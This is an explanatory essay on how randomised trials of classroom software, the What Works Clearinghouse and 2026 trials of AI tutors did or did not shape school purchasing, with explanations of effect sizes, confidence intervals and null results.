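# Why educational technology evaluations rarely shaped what schools bought, and what that predicts for AI evaluations

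## What an edtech evaluation measures and how schools buy technology

Educational technology, or edtech, is the equipment and software that schools use for teaching. Much of it is software that companies sell to schools, such as arithmetic drills, reading courses that adjust their difficulty to a child's answers, and digital textbooks with built-in tests. Schools often pay by subscription, so they decide whether to renew each time a licence runs out.

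Since the early 2000s, governments and foundations have paid researchers to find out whether educational technology raises test scores. School buyers seem to have made modest use of the findings. For *From the Market to the Classroom* (2019), Morrison, Ross and Cheung surveyed 288 administrators from 54 US school districts and 47 vendors (the companies that sell the products). They found that buyers often relied on small tryouts and recommendations from colleagues elsewhere, and less often on rigorous studies. Outside bodies now test artificial intelligence systems in the hope that buyers and deployers will act on the results, and it is similarly uncertain whether they will.

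The American effort began in 2002, when the No Child Left Behind Act pressed schools to choose programs with "scientifically based research" behind them. The Education Sciences Reform Act of the same year established the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the research arm of the US Department of Education, according to the catalogue entry for the What Works Clearinghouse's *Procedures Handbook, Version 4.1* (2020). Education Week reports that the department began to fund controlled studies in a field that case studies and observation had dominated, and that in 2002 it also launched the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC), which reviews such studies for educators. In 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), which let districts adopt any evidence-based approach to improving schools and sorted evidence into four tiers.

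### What a trial estimates

A district can use a randomised trial to find out whether a maths program works. Researchers assign pupils, classes or whole schools by lot either to use the program or to carry on as before, and everyone sits the same test at the end. Because the groups are chosen at random, they start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the gap in scores at the end is too large to put down to luck, the program probably caused it. Simply comparing schools that chose the program with schools that did not is less reliable, because the schools that chose it may have keener principals or better-prepared pupils.

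Pupils dropping out can bias a trial's results, since those who remain may differ from those who left. The What Works Clearinghouse therefore denies its top rating to trials that lose too many pupils. Its reviewers also reject tests that match too closely what the program taught, because they give the pupils who used it an unfair advantage.

An evaluation estimates a program's effect relative to what the comparison group receives. Pupils in that group still have maths lessons, and perhaps other software, so a result near zero can mean that the program did about as well as what the school already had. Many evaluators also use an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every pupil they assigned to the software, including those who barely logged in. This analysis estimates the effect of giving a product to schools, which can be much smaller than the effect on a pupil who uses it as the vendor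 recommends.

To put results from different tests on one scale, researchers divide the gap between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. The quotient is the effect size:

effect size = (average with the program − average without it) ÷ SD

If the program group averages 510 points and the comparison group 500 on a test with a standard deviation (SD) of 40, the effect size is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25 SD. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. In the conversion table of the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a website that reviews research on school programs, an effect of 0.20 SD moves that pupil to the 58th percentile and 0.30 SD to the 62nd.

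The same 0.25 SD gain moves a pupil up fewer percentiles if they start further from the middle, because fewer classmates have scores just above theirs. A pupil at the 10th percentile would reach only about the 15th. A percentile gain quoted in a sales brochure therefore depends on the pupil's starting point.

An effect of 0.25 SD on standardised reading and maths tests is large compared with the effects of other education programs, and 0.50 would be huge, according to *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, a federal guide for researchers. An older rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but he drew it from the social and behavioural sciences in general. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36 percent of the effects that randomised education trials measured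 on standardised tests were below 0.05 SD.

An analyst can also inflate the effect size, accidentally or deliberately, by dividing by the wrong SD. School averages vary much less than individual pupils' scores, so dividing by the SD of school averages makes the effect size about twice as large for the same gain, as the federal guide shows. A buyer comparing two vendors' effect sizes needs to know which SD each vendor used.

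Even with random assignment, one group may do better by luck, so evaluators usually check for statistical significance. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Procedures Handbook, Version 4.0* calls a result significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than one time in 20 when the program has no effect. People often misread this threshold as a 5 percent chance that the finding is a fluke, an error that Evidence for Learning's *Statistical significance*, an Australian guide to reading trials, warns against. The calculation assumes the program has no effect, so it cannot also give the probability that this is true. Significance also does not measure importance, since a large enough trial can find a trivial effect significant and a small one can miss a valuable effect.

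A confidence interval, which is a range around the estimate, gives more information. Researchers build it so that if they repeated a trial many times, 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true effect. In large education trials the range typically extends about 0.12 SD on either side of the estimate, as Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis note in *Should We Communicate the Uncertainty of Educational Effects to Teachers?* For the imaginary maths program, that gives a range of 0.13 to 0.37 SD. A district could act on this, since even the low end would take the average pupil to the 55th percentile, and the high end to the 64th.

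*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 trials, involving 1.2 million pupils, commissioned by a US federal evaluation centre and England's Education Endowment Foundation. The trials covered all kinds of teaching programs, including software, and the average effect was 0.06 SD. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* explains that, with an effect this size, a randomly chosen pupil who had the program would outscore a randomly chosen pupil who didn't 51.7 percent of the time. With the usual margin of error, the range around 0.06 is −0.06 to 0.18, so the program might do slight harm, nothing, or a useful amount of good.

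Lortie-Forgues and Inglis call such a trial uninformative, because its data fit both a program that works and one that does not. They calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which is how many times more likely the data are if the program works than if it does nothing. They classed a trial as uninformative if this factor fell between one third and three. They found that 40 percent of the trials were uninformative, 38 percent gave evidence of no effect and 23 percent gave evidence of a benefit. A null result, meaning one that researchers cannot distinguish from zero, may therefore be either uninformative or evidence of no effect, and only the interval or a similar calculation shows which.

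Trials with a median of 2,386 pupils are so imprecise because researchers often have to assign whole schools, and pupils in the same school resemble one another. When a study gives no figure of its own, the What Works Clearinghouse assumes that a fifth of the variation in achievement lies between schools. For a trial with 24 schools of 100 pupils each, the standard correction divides the 2,400 pupils by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.20, or 20.8, which makes the trial about as precise as one with 115 unrelated pupils. Adjusting for earlier test scores recovers much of the lost precision. Adding schools helps far more than adding pupils from the same schools, but schools are expensive to recruit.

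### Who buys, and with what money

The main buyer in the United States is the school district, the local public body that runs an area's schools. Most of its budget comes from state and local taxes, with a smaller share from federal grants. Congress sent extra emergency money during the pandemic, which could have led districts to buy many more new materials. But in a 2022 survey reported by K-12 Dive, researchers found no significant link between a district's relief money per pupil and its teachers' regular use of new materials.

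How schools buy a product depends heavily on the type of product. A core curriculum is the main course for a subject and year, on paper or on screen, which teachers are supposed to work through. Choosing one is a big, slow decision. According to EdWeek Market Brief's *Who Has the Most Influence Over Curriculum Purchases?*, people in four to eight job roles have substantial influence over the choice, and curriculum and instruction staff have the most.

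Supplementary products, such as practice software or a catch-up course for weak readers, are used alongside core products. In many of the districts that Morrison and colleagues studied, schools could buy supplementary products with their own funds. Central staff complained that this led to incompatible systems and to schools paying for products that duplicated ones the district already had. Principals were more supportive of school purchasing. Asked whether schools should have significant autonomy in buying edtech, they averaged 3.51 on a five-point scale, while the four groups of central administrators averaged between 2.12 and 2.67.

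Teachers buy materials too. Education Week (2022) reported that more than half spent at least $100 on them in the 2021–22 school year, and about a quarter spent $300 or more. Some vendors market directly to teachers with free trials, hoping to win a contract with the school or district.

*Why Most Teachers Mix and Match Curricula* (Schwartz, 2025), an account of a national survey by the research organisation RAND, reports that the average teacher uses two core curricula and five supplementary resources. A trial of one supplementary program therefore tests one of about seven resources in use, against a comparison group with its own mix, and that alone would keep most effect sizes small.

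It is harder to say whose opinion counts most. In the survey by Morrison and colleagues, 99 percent of respondents described the district's technology director as at least moderately involved in buying edtech, compared with 96 percent for curriculum directors, 91 percent for principals, 87 percent for superintendents (the districts' chief executives), and 83 percent for teachers. Tech & Learning's *The State of School Purchasing Report (2026)* found nearly the reverse order. Of its 2,277 respondents, 61 percent named school-level administrators as key influencers and 59 percent named teaching staff, against 52 percent for technology directors and 46 percent for superintendents. The two surveys asked different questions, and neither used a random sample. One recruited through professional associations and the other through the readers of trade publications. Both results are consistent with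 a market in which a district-wide contract goes through the central office and a single school's subscription may not.

Schools' buying is also less seasonal than it was. In the Tech & Learning survey, 54 percent of respondents made final decisions on a rolling basis through the year, while 33 percent still made them in spring or summer. A trial that follows pupils for a school year before anyone analyses the scores will finish too late for many of those decisions.

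### From a trial to a purchase

For a finding to change what a school buys, six things have to happen:

1. Somebody runs a trial of the product. The Education Endowment Foundation spends around £500,000 on each of its own, so most products will never have one of that kind.
2. The result is informative, in the sense that it shows with some confidence that the product works or that it does not.
3. Somebody reviews the study, checks its quality and puts the finding into a form that a non-specialist can use.
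4. A buyer learns of the finding while the decision is still open.
5. The buyer gives it weight against price, convenience, colleagues' opinions and everything else.
6. The finding affects renewal, so that schools keep products that work and drop those that do not.

The later steps resemble the stages in a theory by the sociologist Everett Rogers, which Morrison and colleagues used to design their survey. In Rogers's account, a person first hears of an innovation, then forms an opinion, decides, puts it to use, and finally confirms or reverses the decision. Renewal corresponds to this last stage, so a trial published after the contract is signed can still affect the decision to renew. District staff told Morrison and colleagues that poor support after the sale would also influence whether they renewed, and a trial of test scores hardly measures support.

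Losses at each step of such a chain compound. If half of all findings passed each step, fewer than 2 percent would pass all six. If four in five passed each step, only about a quarter would pass all six. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, and a finding can also skip a step, as when a vendor takes a favourable study straight to a superintendent. Still, evaluations could have little effect on purchases even if no step failed completely.

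There are four possible explanations for the weak link between trials and purchases, and more than one may be true. The first is that the evidence is poor. Few products have good independent studies, many studies are inconclusive, and buyers learn to discount the rest, like the curriculum director who told Morrison and colleagues that "almost all those vendors can produce results". The second is that buyers have other priorities, such as subscription costs and fit with state standards, which were the source of the top deal-breakers in the Tech & Learning survey. The third is that vendors have little to gain from an independent trial if a demonstration and a friendly reference will close the sale. The fourth is that buyers want to know whether a product will work in their own schools, while a trial estimates an average effect across many schools. One technology director wanted to see a product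 tried "in our own context, on our own systems, with our own students".

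## What large trials of classroom software found

The No Child Left Behind Act also ordered the Department of Education to study, using control groups, whether educational technology raises achievement. The study cost more than $14 million, and its last results came out seven years after the law. Most of the difficulties in later trials, including trials of AI tutors, had already appeared in this study.

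### The federal software study

The department hired two research organisations, Mathematica Policy Research and SRI International, and in September 2003 invited developers to submit products. It received 160 submissions. According to *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007), the team cut these to 40 by looking for earlier evidence that a product worked and for developers who could supply and train schools across the country. Two panels of outside experts reviewed the candidates, and the department chose 16 products in January 2004. It knew this procedure favoured products with a good record, and preferred that to spending the money on products with little evidence that they worked.

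Some accounts of the study give 15 products and others give 16. The department chose 16, but the report analyses 15: five for first-grade reading, four for fourth-grade reading, three for sixth-grade maths and three for algebra. One district withdrew because it could not get its product to run, which may explain the difference.

The team recruited 33 districts and 132 schools, generally poorer and more urban than average. In each school, the team drew lots to decide which volunteer teachers would use the product. The others taught as usual and could use other software. Comparing teachers within the same school removes differences between schools from the estimate, which makes it more precise than if the team had assigned whole schools. The report's summary gives a total of 439 teachers, but its account of who left gives 428. The team drew lots for 526 and later dropped 98, mostly because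 they had changed grade or school or stopped teaching. The analysis covered 9,424 pupils, who sat tests in autumn 2004 and spring 2005.

The team found no significant difference in test scores in any of the four product groups. On a scale with a national average of 50, first graders scored 50.2 in reading with the software and 49.5 without it, and fourth graders scored 42.1 and 41.7. Sixth graders scored 52.2 and 50.8 in math on the same scale. These gaps were between 0.02 and 0.07 standard deviations. Algebra pupils answered 37.3 percent of the questions correctly with the software and 38.1 percent without it. Licences cost about $100 a pupil for the year in first grade and about $15 in algebra.

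Earlier reviews had put the average effect of such software at 0.30 to 0.45 SD, though many of the studies behind them were small or badly designed. The federal trial could reliably detect effects of about 0.09 SD in each reading group and 0.12 or 0.13 SD in the maths groups, so it is good evidence that these products, as these schools used them, did not produce gains as large as the reviews had reported. It could not reliably detect a gain of 0.05 SD, and more than a third of the effects in Kraft's collection of education trials were smaller than 0.05 SD.

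Even so, 88 to 92 percent of the teachers who used the products, depending on the grade, said they would do so again. Buyers in this market rely heavily on colleagues' recommendations, and a neighbouring district that asked these teachers for a reference would have heard mostly good things about software that had made no measurable difference to scores.

### The vendors' objections and the second report

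The industry disputed the findings at once. *Major Study on Software Stirs Debate* (Trotter, 2007) reported companies' complaints that the government had published results only for groups of products, though some products had done better than others in their group. Developers had accepted this condition when they volunteered. Congress had asked whether technology works in general, and estimating a group average takes fewer classrooms than estimating the effect of each product. Still, the complaint was fair from a buyer's point of view, because a school choosing a reading program needs to know how well that program works, and an average across five programs doesn't show that.

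Other objections concerned how schools used the software. THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007) quoted the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, which had heard that pupils spent too little time on the products and that vendors had too few chances to train teachers. The association also said that a first year is too early to judge. These objections have some merit. In first grade, 95 percent of teachers felt prepared at the end of the initial training, but only 60 percent still did when observers visited in the autumn. However, the vendors gave the training, and the researchers made conditions easier than usual by paying teachers to attend it and buying computers, servers and headphones where schools lacked them. A district buying the same products on its own would probably have had more trouble.

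The sharpest dispute was over how little pupils used the software, which took up only about a tenth of lesson time in the subject. Margaret Honey, a researcher who had advised on the study's design, told Trotter she was baffled that anyone expected a major effect from so little use. Mark Dynarski, who led the study, replied that the amount of use reflected the teachers' sound professional judgement. He had measured what happens when a school receives the software, whereas Honey wanted to know what it could do. Dynarski's result is the better guide for a district, unless it can get pupils to use a product more than the volunteer teachers' pupils did.

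In *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*, the second report under that title, Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues (2009) tested the claim that one year was too short by comparing the first and second years of 115 teachers who stayed in the study. The software's effect improved significantly in algebra, worsened significantly in sixth-grade maths, and did not change significantly in first-grade or fourth-grade reading. Average use rose in fourth-grade reading and algebra. It fell in sixth-grade maths and first-grade reading, most sharply in the latter, from about 43 hours a year to about 20. They found no significant link between the changes in use and the changes in effect.

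With the developers' consent, the second report also gave results for ten individual products, using data from both years. The table shows them, with the reading and sixth-grade results converted to standard deviations.

| Product | Grade and subject | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination Reading | First, reading | 0.09 SD | −0.07 to 0.26 |
| Headsprout | First, reading | 0.01 SD | −0.09 to 0.12 |
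| Plato Focus | First, reading | 0.02 SD | −0.11 to 0.16 |
| Waterford Early Reading Program | First, reading | 0.02 SD | −0.12 to 0.16 |
| Academy of Reading | Fourth, reading | −0.01 SD | −0.11 to 0.09 |
| LeapTrack | Fourth, reading | 0.09 SD | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Achieve Now | Sixth, maths | −0.03 SD | −0.17 to 0.11 |
| Larson Pre-Algebra | Sixth, maths | 0.11 SD | −0.04 to 0.27 |
| Larson Algebra I | Algebra | −0.10 percentage points | −2.31 to 2.11 |
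| Cognitive Tutor Algebra I | Algebra | −1.28 percentage points | −3.62 to 1.06 |

Only LeapTrack, a supplementary reading program, had a statistically significant effect, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Destination Reading had almost the same estimated effect and Larson Pre-Algebra a larger one, but their confidence intervals were more than twice as wide as LeapTrack's and included zero. These results do not show that LeapTrack worked and the other two did not, though a buyer who looked only at statistical significance would conclude that.

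With ten products in the trial, one might also look good by luck. If none of them worked, the chance of at least one result as strong as LeapTrack's would be about 5 percent, compared with about half a percent for a single product. LeapTrack's gain was probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than if LeapTrack had been tested alone.

Campuzano and colleagues warned readers not to rank the products, because different districts had volunteered for each one. Christopher Dede, a Harvard professor of learning technologies, told Viadero (2009), in *Reading, Math Software Found to Have Little Effect on Scores*, that the report gave superintendents no strong basis for a decision. Dynarski said that the results need not deter a school that already had the hardware and wanted one of the products, and that a sceptical school short of money could use them to support its doubts. On that reading,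 most buyers could do what they were already inclined to do.

### Three reasons for a null result

A trial can produce a null result because the product does not work, because pupils barely used it, or because the trial was too imprecise to detect an effect. A buyer should drop a product that does not work. If pupils barely used it, the buyer should ask whether its own schools would use it more. If the trial was imprecise, the buyer has learned little and needs other evidence.

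A trial's confidence interval shows how precise its estimate is. In the trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reviewed, the interval was 0.30 SD wide on average. Centered on their average effect of 0.06 SD, an interval of that width runs from −0.09 to 0.21 SD. A program with an effect at the bottom of that range would move an average pupil down to the 46th percentile, and one at the top would move the same pupil up to the 58th. A school would want to avoid the first program and might well pay for the second.

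The results in the federal table vary in precision. The result for Larson Pre-Algebra is inconclusive because the effect could be anything from slight harm to a substantial benefit. The interval for Academy of Reading has an upper limit of 0.09 SD, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least with the amount of use it got.

Software logs from the federal study's first-grade classes show that pupils used the products for an average of 29 hours over the year, ranging from 8 hours for one product to 61 for another. Teachers estimated an average of 48 hours, so a district that surveys its teachers about use may overestimate it. Three quarters of the comparison teachers also used some reading software, for an average of about 10 hours a year across the whole comparison group, which further reduced the difference in software use between the two groups.

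As a rule of thumb, only about 5 percent of pupils use a typical product as its makers direct. Researchers call this the "five-percent problem", and Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes it as a plague on educational technology. Vendors sometimes report results for that group alone, but those pupils may be keener or better supported than the rest, and might have done well with any product.

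A randomised trial allows a fairer estimate of the effect on users:

effect on users = effect on everyone offered the product ÷ share who used it

Suppose a fifth of pupils use a program and the average effect across all pupils is 0.04 SD. If the program does nothing for pupils who do not use it, the estimated effect on users is 0.04 divided by one fifth, or 0.20 SD. The margin of error must also be divided by one fifth, so a margin of 0.12 SD either side of the average becomes 0.60 SD either side of the estimate for users, which is far too wide to guide anyone. Low use therefore shrinks the average effect across all pupils and makes the effect on users harder to estimate precisely.

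A buyer can conclude that a product does not work only if the confidence interval for its effect is narrow and close to zero, and records show that pupils used the product. Few of the federal results meet both conditions. They show fairly precisely that light use of these products did little, but not what heavier use would have done. In fourth grade, the software had larger effects where teachers reported more use. But the trials did not assign how much teachers used it, so better teaching or better-organised schools could explain the pattern.

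### Trials with clearer gains

Maths practice software has a better record than the federal study might suggest. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that it has generally raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations in experiments. The trials the paper cites include a 2014 study of Cognitive Tutor, led by John Pane of RAND, and a 2016 study of ASSISTments, a platform where teachers set short practice exercises and pupils get instant feedback.

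The results for one product can depend heavily on the trial, as they did for Cognitive Tutor. In an early study, eight junior high teachers taught some of their classes with it and others from their usual textbook, and the Cognitive Tutor classes scored higher on an algebra test. In the federal study, its estimated effect was slightly negative, with an interval that included zero. But Viadero reported gains about the size of LeapTrack's among the federal study's algebra teachers who had two years' practice with their product. A district could reasonably have bought or rejected Cognitive Tutor depending on which of these results it had read.

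Teachers' involvement may matter as much as the software. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, a study of Khan Academy in India, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal argue that such software often underperforms at scale because of problems putting it to use. Teachers have to get past technical hurdles, rearrange lessons and find time, while unsure that the product works. Trial results from schools with plenty of support may be a poor guide to how the software will perform in a school that buys only the licence.

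### AI tutors in 2026

Older practice software could mark a pupil's answer wrong and show a prewritten hint. An AI tutor built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can discuss the pupil's particular mistake. Results from several randomised trials of such tutors came out in 2026, ranging from a large gain to a large loss.

The largest gain came from a trial in Sierra Leone, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Google and its partner Fab AI ran the trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and seldom gives solutions. Pupils worked in pairs, and their teachers planned each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher than the others on a test written and administered by an outside organisation,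 Oxford MeasurEd. The interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, about 1.5 times as wide as the average in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's trials. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the lessons helped, but weak evidence of how much.

Use was unusually high, with 69 percent of pupils reaching the 12 hours that Google had asked for per class. Google reports an effect of about 0.38 SD for pupils who completed the 12 hours, which is the 0.26 SD effect divided by 0.69. That calculation assumes that a pupil with 11 hours gained nothing. Google also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which would make the gain from 12 hours about 0.19 SD, half as much.

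Pupils who started ahead gained more. The effect rose by about 0.20 SD for each SD of starting ability, so a pupil one SD below the average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

Google says the average gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, based on how much pupils in low- and middle-income countries usually learn in a year. Such conversions depend heavily on the rate of yearly progress they assume. Barshay reports on a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to about 6,000 pupils in an Arizona district. The nonprofit that commissioned the study equated 0.11 SD with three months of learning. At Google's rate, 0.11 SD would be six to nine months. The Arizona study was not randomised, so the pupils who used Goblins more may have been more motivated.

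Oreopoulos and Low ran their Tennessee trial in conditions more typical for an American buyer. In each of 18 middle schools, they randomly chose one or two grades in which pupils behind in maths would spend their daily catch-up sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was available beside each problem and gave hints instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included some practice software.

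Over two years, the pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year on the district's benchmark test. The researchers also registered the state's annual test as a main outcome but have yet to add those results. They estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part for a full year. Khan, the company's founder, anchored on the 0.14 estimate in his post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That estimate is legitimate, because the lower figures include pupils who had caught up and left the sessions. But a district will have such pupils too, so the lower figures are a better guide to the average gain among all the pupils it enrols.

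The trial gives little reason to credit the AI for the gains, which were similar to those other research finds for Khan Academy without a tutor. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The package as a whole had a positive result, but the tutor's own result was close to null, most likely because pupils used it so little. Use has been even lower in other schools. LA School Report cites a Stanford study in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and about five in another, when the program expected two 30-minute sessions.

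*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial at the University of Maryland with the opposite result. The trial randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to add the university's own AI study assistant to their courses or to teach without it. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students with access also took part much less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions.

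The size of the loss is hard to explain. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of the students who had access ever used the assistant. If it harmed only its users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to drop a middling student to the bottom 1 percent. Bartanen thinks such low use should have produced no detectable effect, and that the finding is not believable as it stands. Access may have changed something else, such as how instructors taught. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or marking could also account for part of the gap. Liu and colleagues themselves say that any interpretation must allow for the wider use of AI at the university. Even if the loss is real, the trial tested something closer to a question-answering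 service than a tutor, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode.

Whether an AI tutor gives direct answers can affect how students score on later exams. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of experiments, describes a trial in which 839 Turkish high school students practised maths with OpenAI's GPT-4. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than the control group, but scored 0.19 SD lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose version withheld direct answers scored about the same as the control group.

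Who decides how students use the tool also seems to matter. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around the chatbot. In Tennessee, students could open the tool with one click, and in Maryland it was optional. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, and the tools improved results on supervised exams among 7,200 students. These trials differ in many other ways, including the students' ages and what the comparison groups received, so nobody can yet say how much of the difference in results comes from the teachers. Buyers still have reason to ask how the schools in a trial organised the work, as well as which product they used.

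### Results that arrive after the product has changed

The federal study began with a law signed in 2002. Pupils used the products from autumn 2004, results for groups of products came out in April 2007, and results for individual products followed in early 2009. The second report's references list a 2003 copyright for the version of Academy of Reading in the study and a 2004 copyright for the version of Larson Pre-Algebra, so a district that read the report in spring 2009 was reading about software that was five or six years old. Some of the developers had sold their product lines by then.

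Results from trials of AI tutors come out much faster but still lag behind new models. The Sierra Leone lessons ended in December 2025, and Google published the results within about six months. The company switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro mid-trial, so the 0.26 SD effect is an average over two models. Google's researchers defend the switch by arguing that a real classroom would also have used the current version. The Maryland results came out in October 2026, but the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

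Some researchers are shortening their trials to keep up with changing products. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) presents a rapid randomised evaluation of Medly, an AI tutoring platform for the science exams that English pupils take at 16, as a way to gather evidence while a product is still being developed. However, a trial of a few weeks cannot show whether a gain lasts through the school year.

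A new version does not always make an old result obsolete. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that the tutor opened by itself soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. The company made a broader redesign after the trial's lessons had ended, so the trial cannot show whether that redesign works. But where low use explains a weak result, a better model alone is unlikely to improve it. A buyer can reasonably ask the vendor for evidence that pupils use the new version more.

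The Maryland results did reach the decision-makers in time. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, had asked for the trial before any release of the assistant to all 40,000 students, and she co-wrote the paper. Palmer (2026) reported in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university was still holding off on a wider release in October 2026. The university had built and tested the tool itself and controlled its release, so the finding did not have to pass through a reviewer, a vendor or a sales meeting to reach the provost.

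## The What Works Clearinghouse and who used it

Most buyers cannot test a product as the University of Maryland did, so school districts have to rely on studies that other people ran. Since 2002 the federally funded What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) has found those studies, discarded the bad ones and explained the rest for American schools.

The clearinghouse had a simpler predecessor, *What Works*, a 65-page booklet of research findings that the Department of Education published in 1986 for parents, teachers and officials. *Is What Works Working?*, Nelson's 2021 dissertation on the clearinghouse, reports that about 14,000 Americans asked for a copy the day after President Reagan spoke about the booklet, and that more than half a million copies were in circulation within a year. Chester Finn, the official who oversaw the booklet, later wrote that it "had little impact on its primary audiences".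 The clearinghouse had the same aim but much stricter rules about evidence.

### How reviewers rate a product

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the clearinghouse in *Improved Dissemination and Timely Product Release* (2010). It found that the clearinghouse spent more on intervention reports than on any other product. These reports each summarize the research on one program, practice or policy, and most cover branded products, such as the reading program Accelerated Reader.

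To write one, staff first gather published and unpublished studies from databases, journals, conferences and public nominations. They then drop any study that is more than 20 years old when work on the topic begins, covers the wrong age group, has no relevant outcome or lacks a suitable comparison group. Until 2010 the clearinghouse accepted only randomised trials and quasi-experiments. In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare groups that they did not assign at random but that looked alike at the start, for example in earlier test scores.

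Two analysts with doctorates then rate each remaining study independently, using a codebook that covers the design, the tests and the statistics. A sound randomised trial can meet the standards "without reservations", but a quasi-experiment can meet them only "with reservations" because its groups may still differ in other ways, such as help at home.

Finally, the reviewers combine the studies that passed and rate the product's effect on each outcome, such as reading comprehension. The six possible ratings are positive, potentially positive, mixed, no discernible effects, potentially negative and negative. The rating depends on the size and direction of the effects, their statistical significance and the quality of the studies. They also estimate how many percentile places an average pupil would gain, and label the amount of evidence "small" or "medium to large". The "medium to large" label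 requires at least two studies, two schools, and 350 pupils or 14 classrooms in total.

By 2010 the reviewers had considered 2,669 studies, and 226 of them (about 8 percent) had met the standards. Some of the others were excluded simply because they were off topic. Even after this filtering, 58 percent of the intervention reports found positive or potentially positive effects. GAO counted 67 programs and practices with a favourable rating, but 51 of those ratings (76 percent) rested on a small amount of evidence.

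Under version 4.0 of the clearinghouse's procedures handbook, which came out later, a product can earn a good rating on little evidence. A "positive" rating takes at least two studies with statistically significant gains, but one study can be enough for "potentially positive" if others do not contradict it. The gain in that one study need not be statistically significant if it is at least 0.25 standard deviations (SD), which a small study can reach by luck. If researchers randomly give half of 100 pupils a product that does nothing, it will appear to raise scores by 0.25 SD or more about one time in ten.

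Only 23 percent of the large trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reviewed gave evidence of a benefit. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because one counts trials and the other counts reports on several studies. Still, the gap suggests that many products with a favourable rating would have done worse in a large trial.

### The dispute over strictness

Some of the people GAO interviewed thought the clearinghouse was too strict. Staff at one of the department's regional educational laboratories, which help states and districts use research, said that so few studies met its standards that educators might find no review of the products they were using or considering. Staff at another laboratory feared that educators who found nothing useful would give up on evidence. Staff at a third wanted the clearinghouse to include less rigorous work, such as case studies of what a product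 costs and how schools use it. The clearinghouse answered that lower standards could undermine the validity of its findings.

Others thought the Clearinghouse was too lenient. Researchers including Robert Slavin objected that it rated products based on brief experiments with few pupils, and one proposed a minimum sample size. Clearinghouse staff replied that a minimum would exclude valuable research and that there was no statistical basis for choosing one. Instead, in 2007 they began publishing a label for the amount of evidence.

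Both complaints had some merit, because the clearinghouse was strict about how researchers formed their groups but relaxed about group size. Nelson's analysis of 811 entries in the clearinghouse's data, each covering one program and one outcome, shows the result for buyers. Half of the entries had no eligible study. About a quarter were rated positive or potentially positive, and a fifth were rated as having no discernible effects. Of the 406 entries with any evidence, about three in five relied on a single study.

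The "no discernible effects" rating is ambiguous, as any null result is. The label for the amount of evidence helps resolve the ambiguity, but only for readers who look at it and know why it matters.

Two other gaps concern information that a buyer needs to interpret a result. In 2008 an expert panel requested by Congress judged the clearinghouse's methods appropriate and made 17 recommendations. The clearinghouse rejected three, including one to set standards for recording what the comparison pupils received, which can determine whether a result near zero is disappointing. Education Week reports that in 2017 the National Institute for Direct Instruction complained that the reviewers ignored whether schools had fully implemented a program. The software industry had raised a similar objection to the 2007 federal study.

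GAO also asked districts that had visited the clearinghouse's site what would make them use it more. Most wanted reviews of programs they were using or considering (68 percent) and more reports of positive effects (67 percent). Only 47 percent chose a broader definition of acceptable studies, although 56 percent wanted some information from studies that might fall short of the standards. On this evidence, the clearinghouse was right to keep its standards but could have said more about weaker studies if it marked them clearly. It could not meet the most popular request by itself, because it had no way to review a product that nobody had tested properly.

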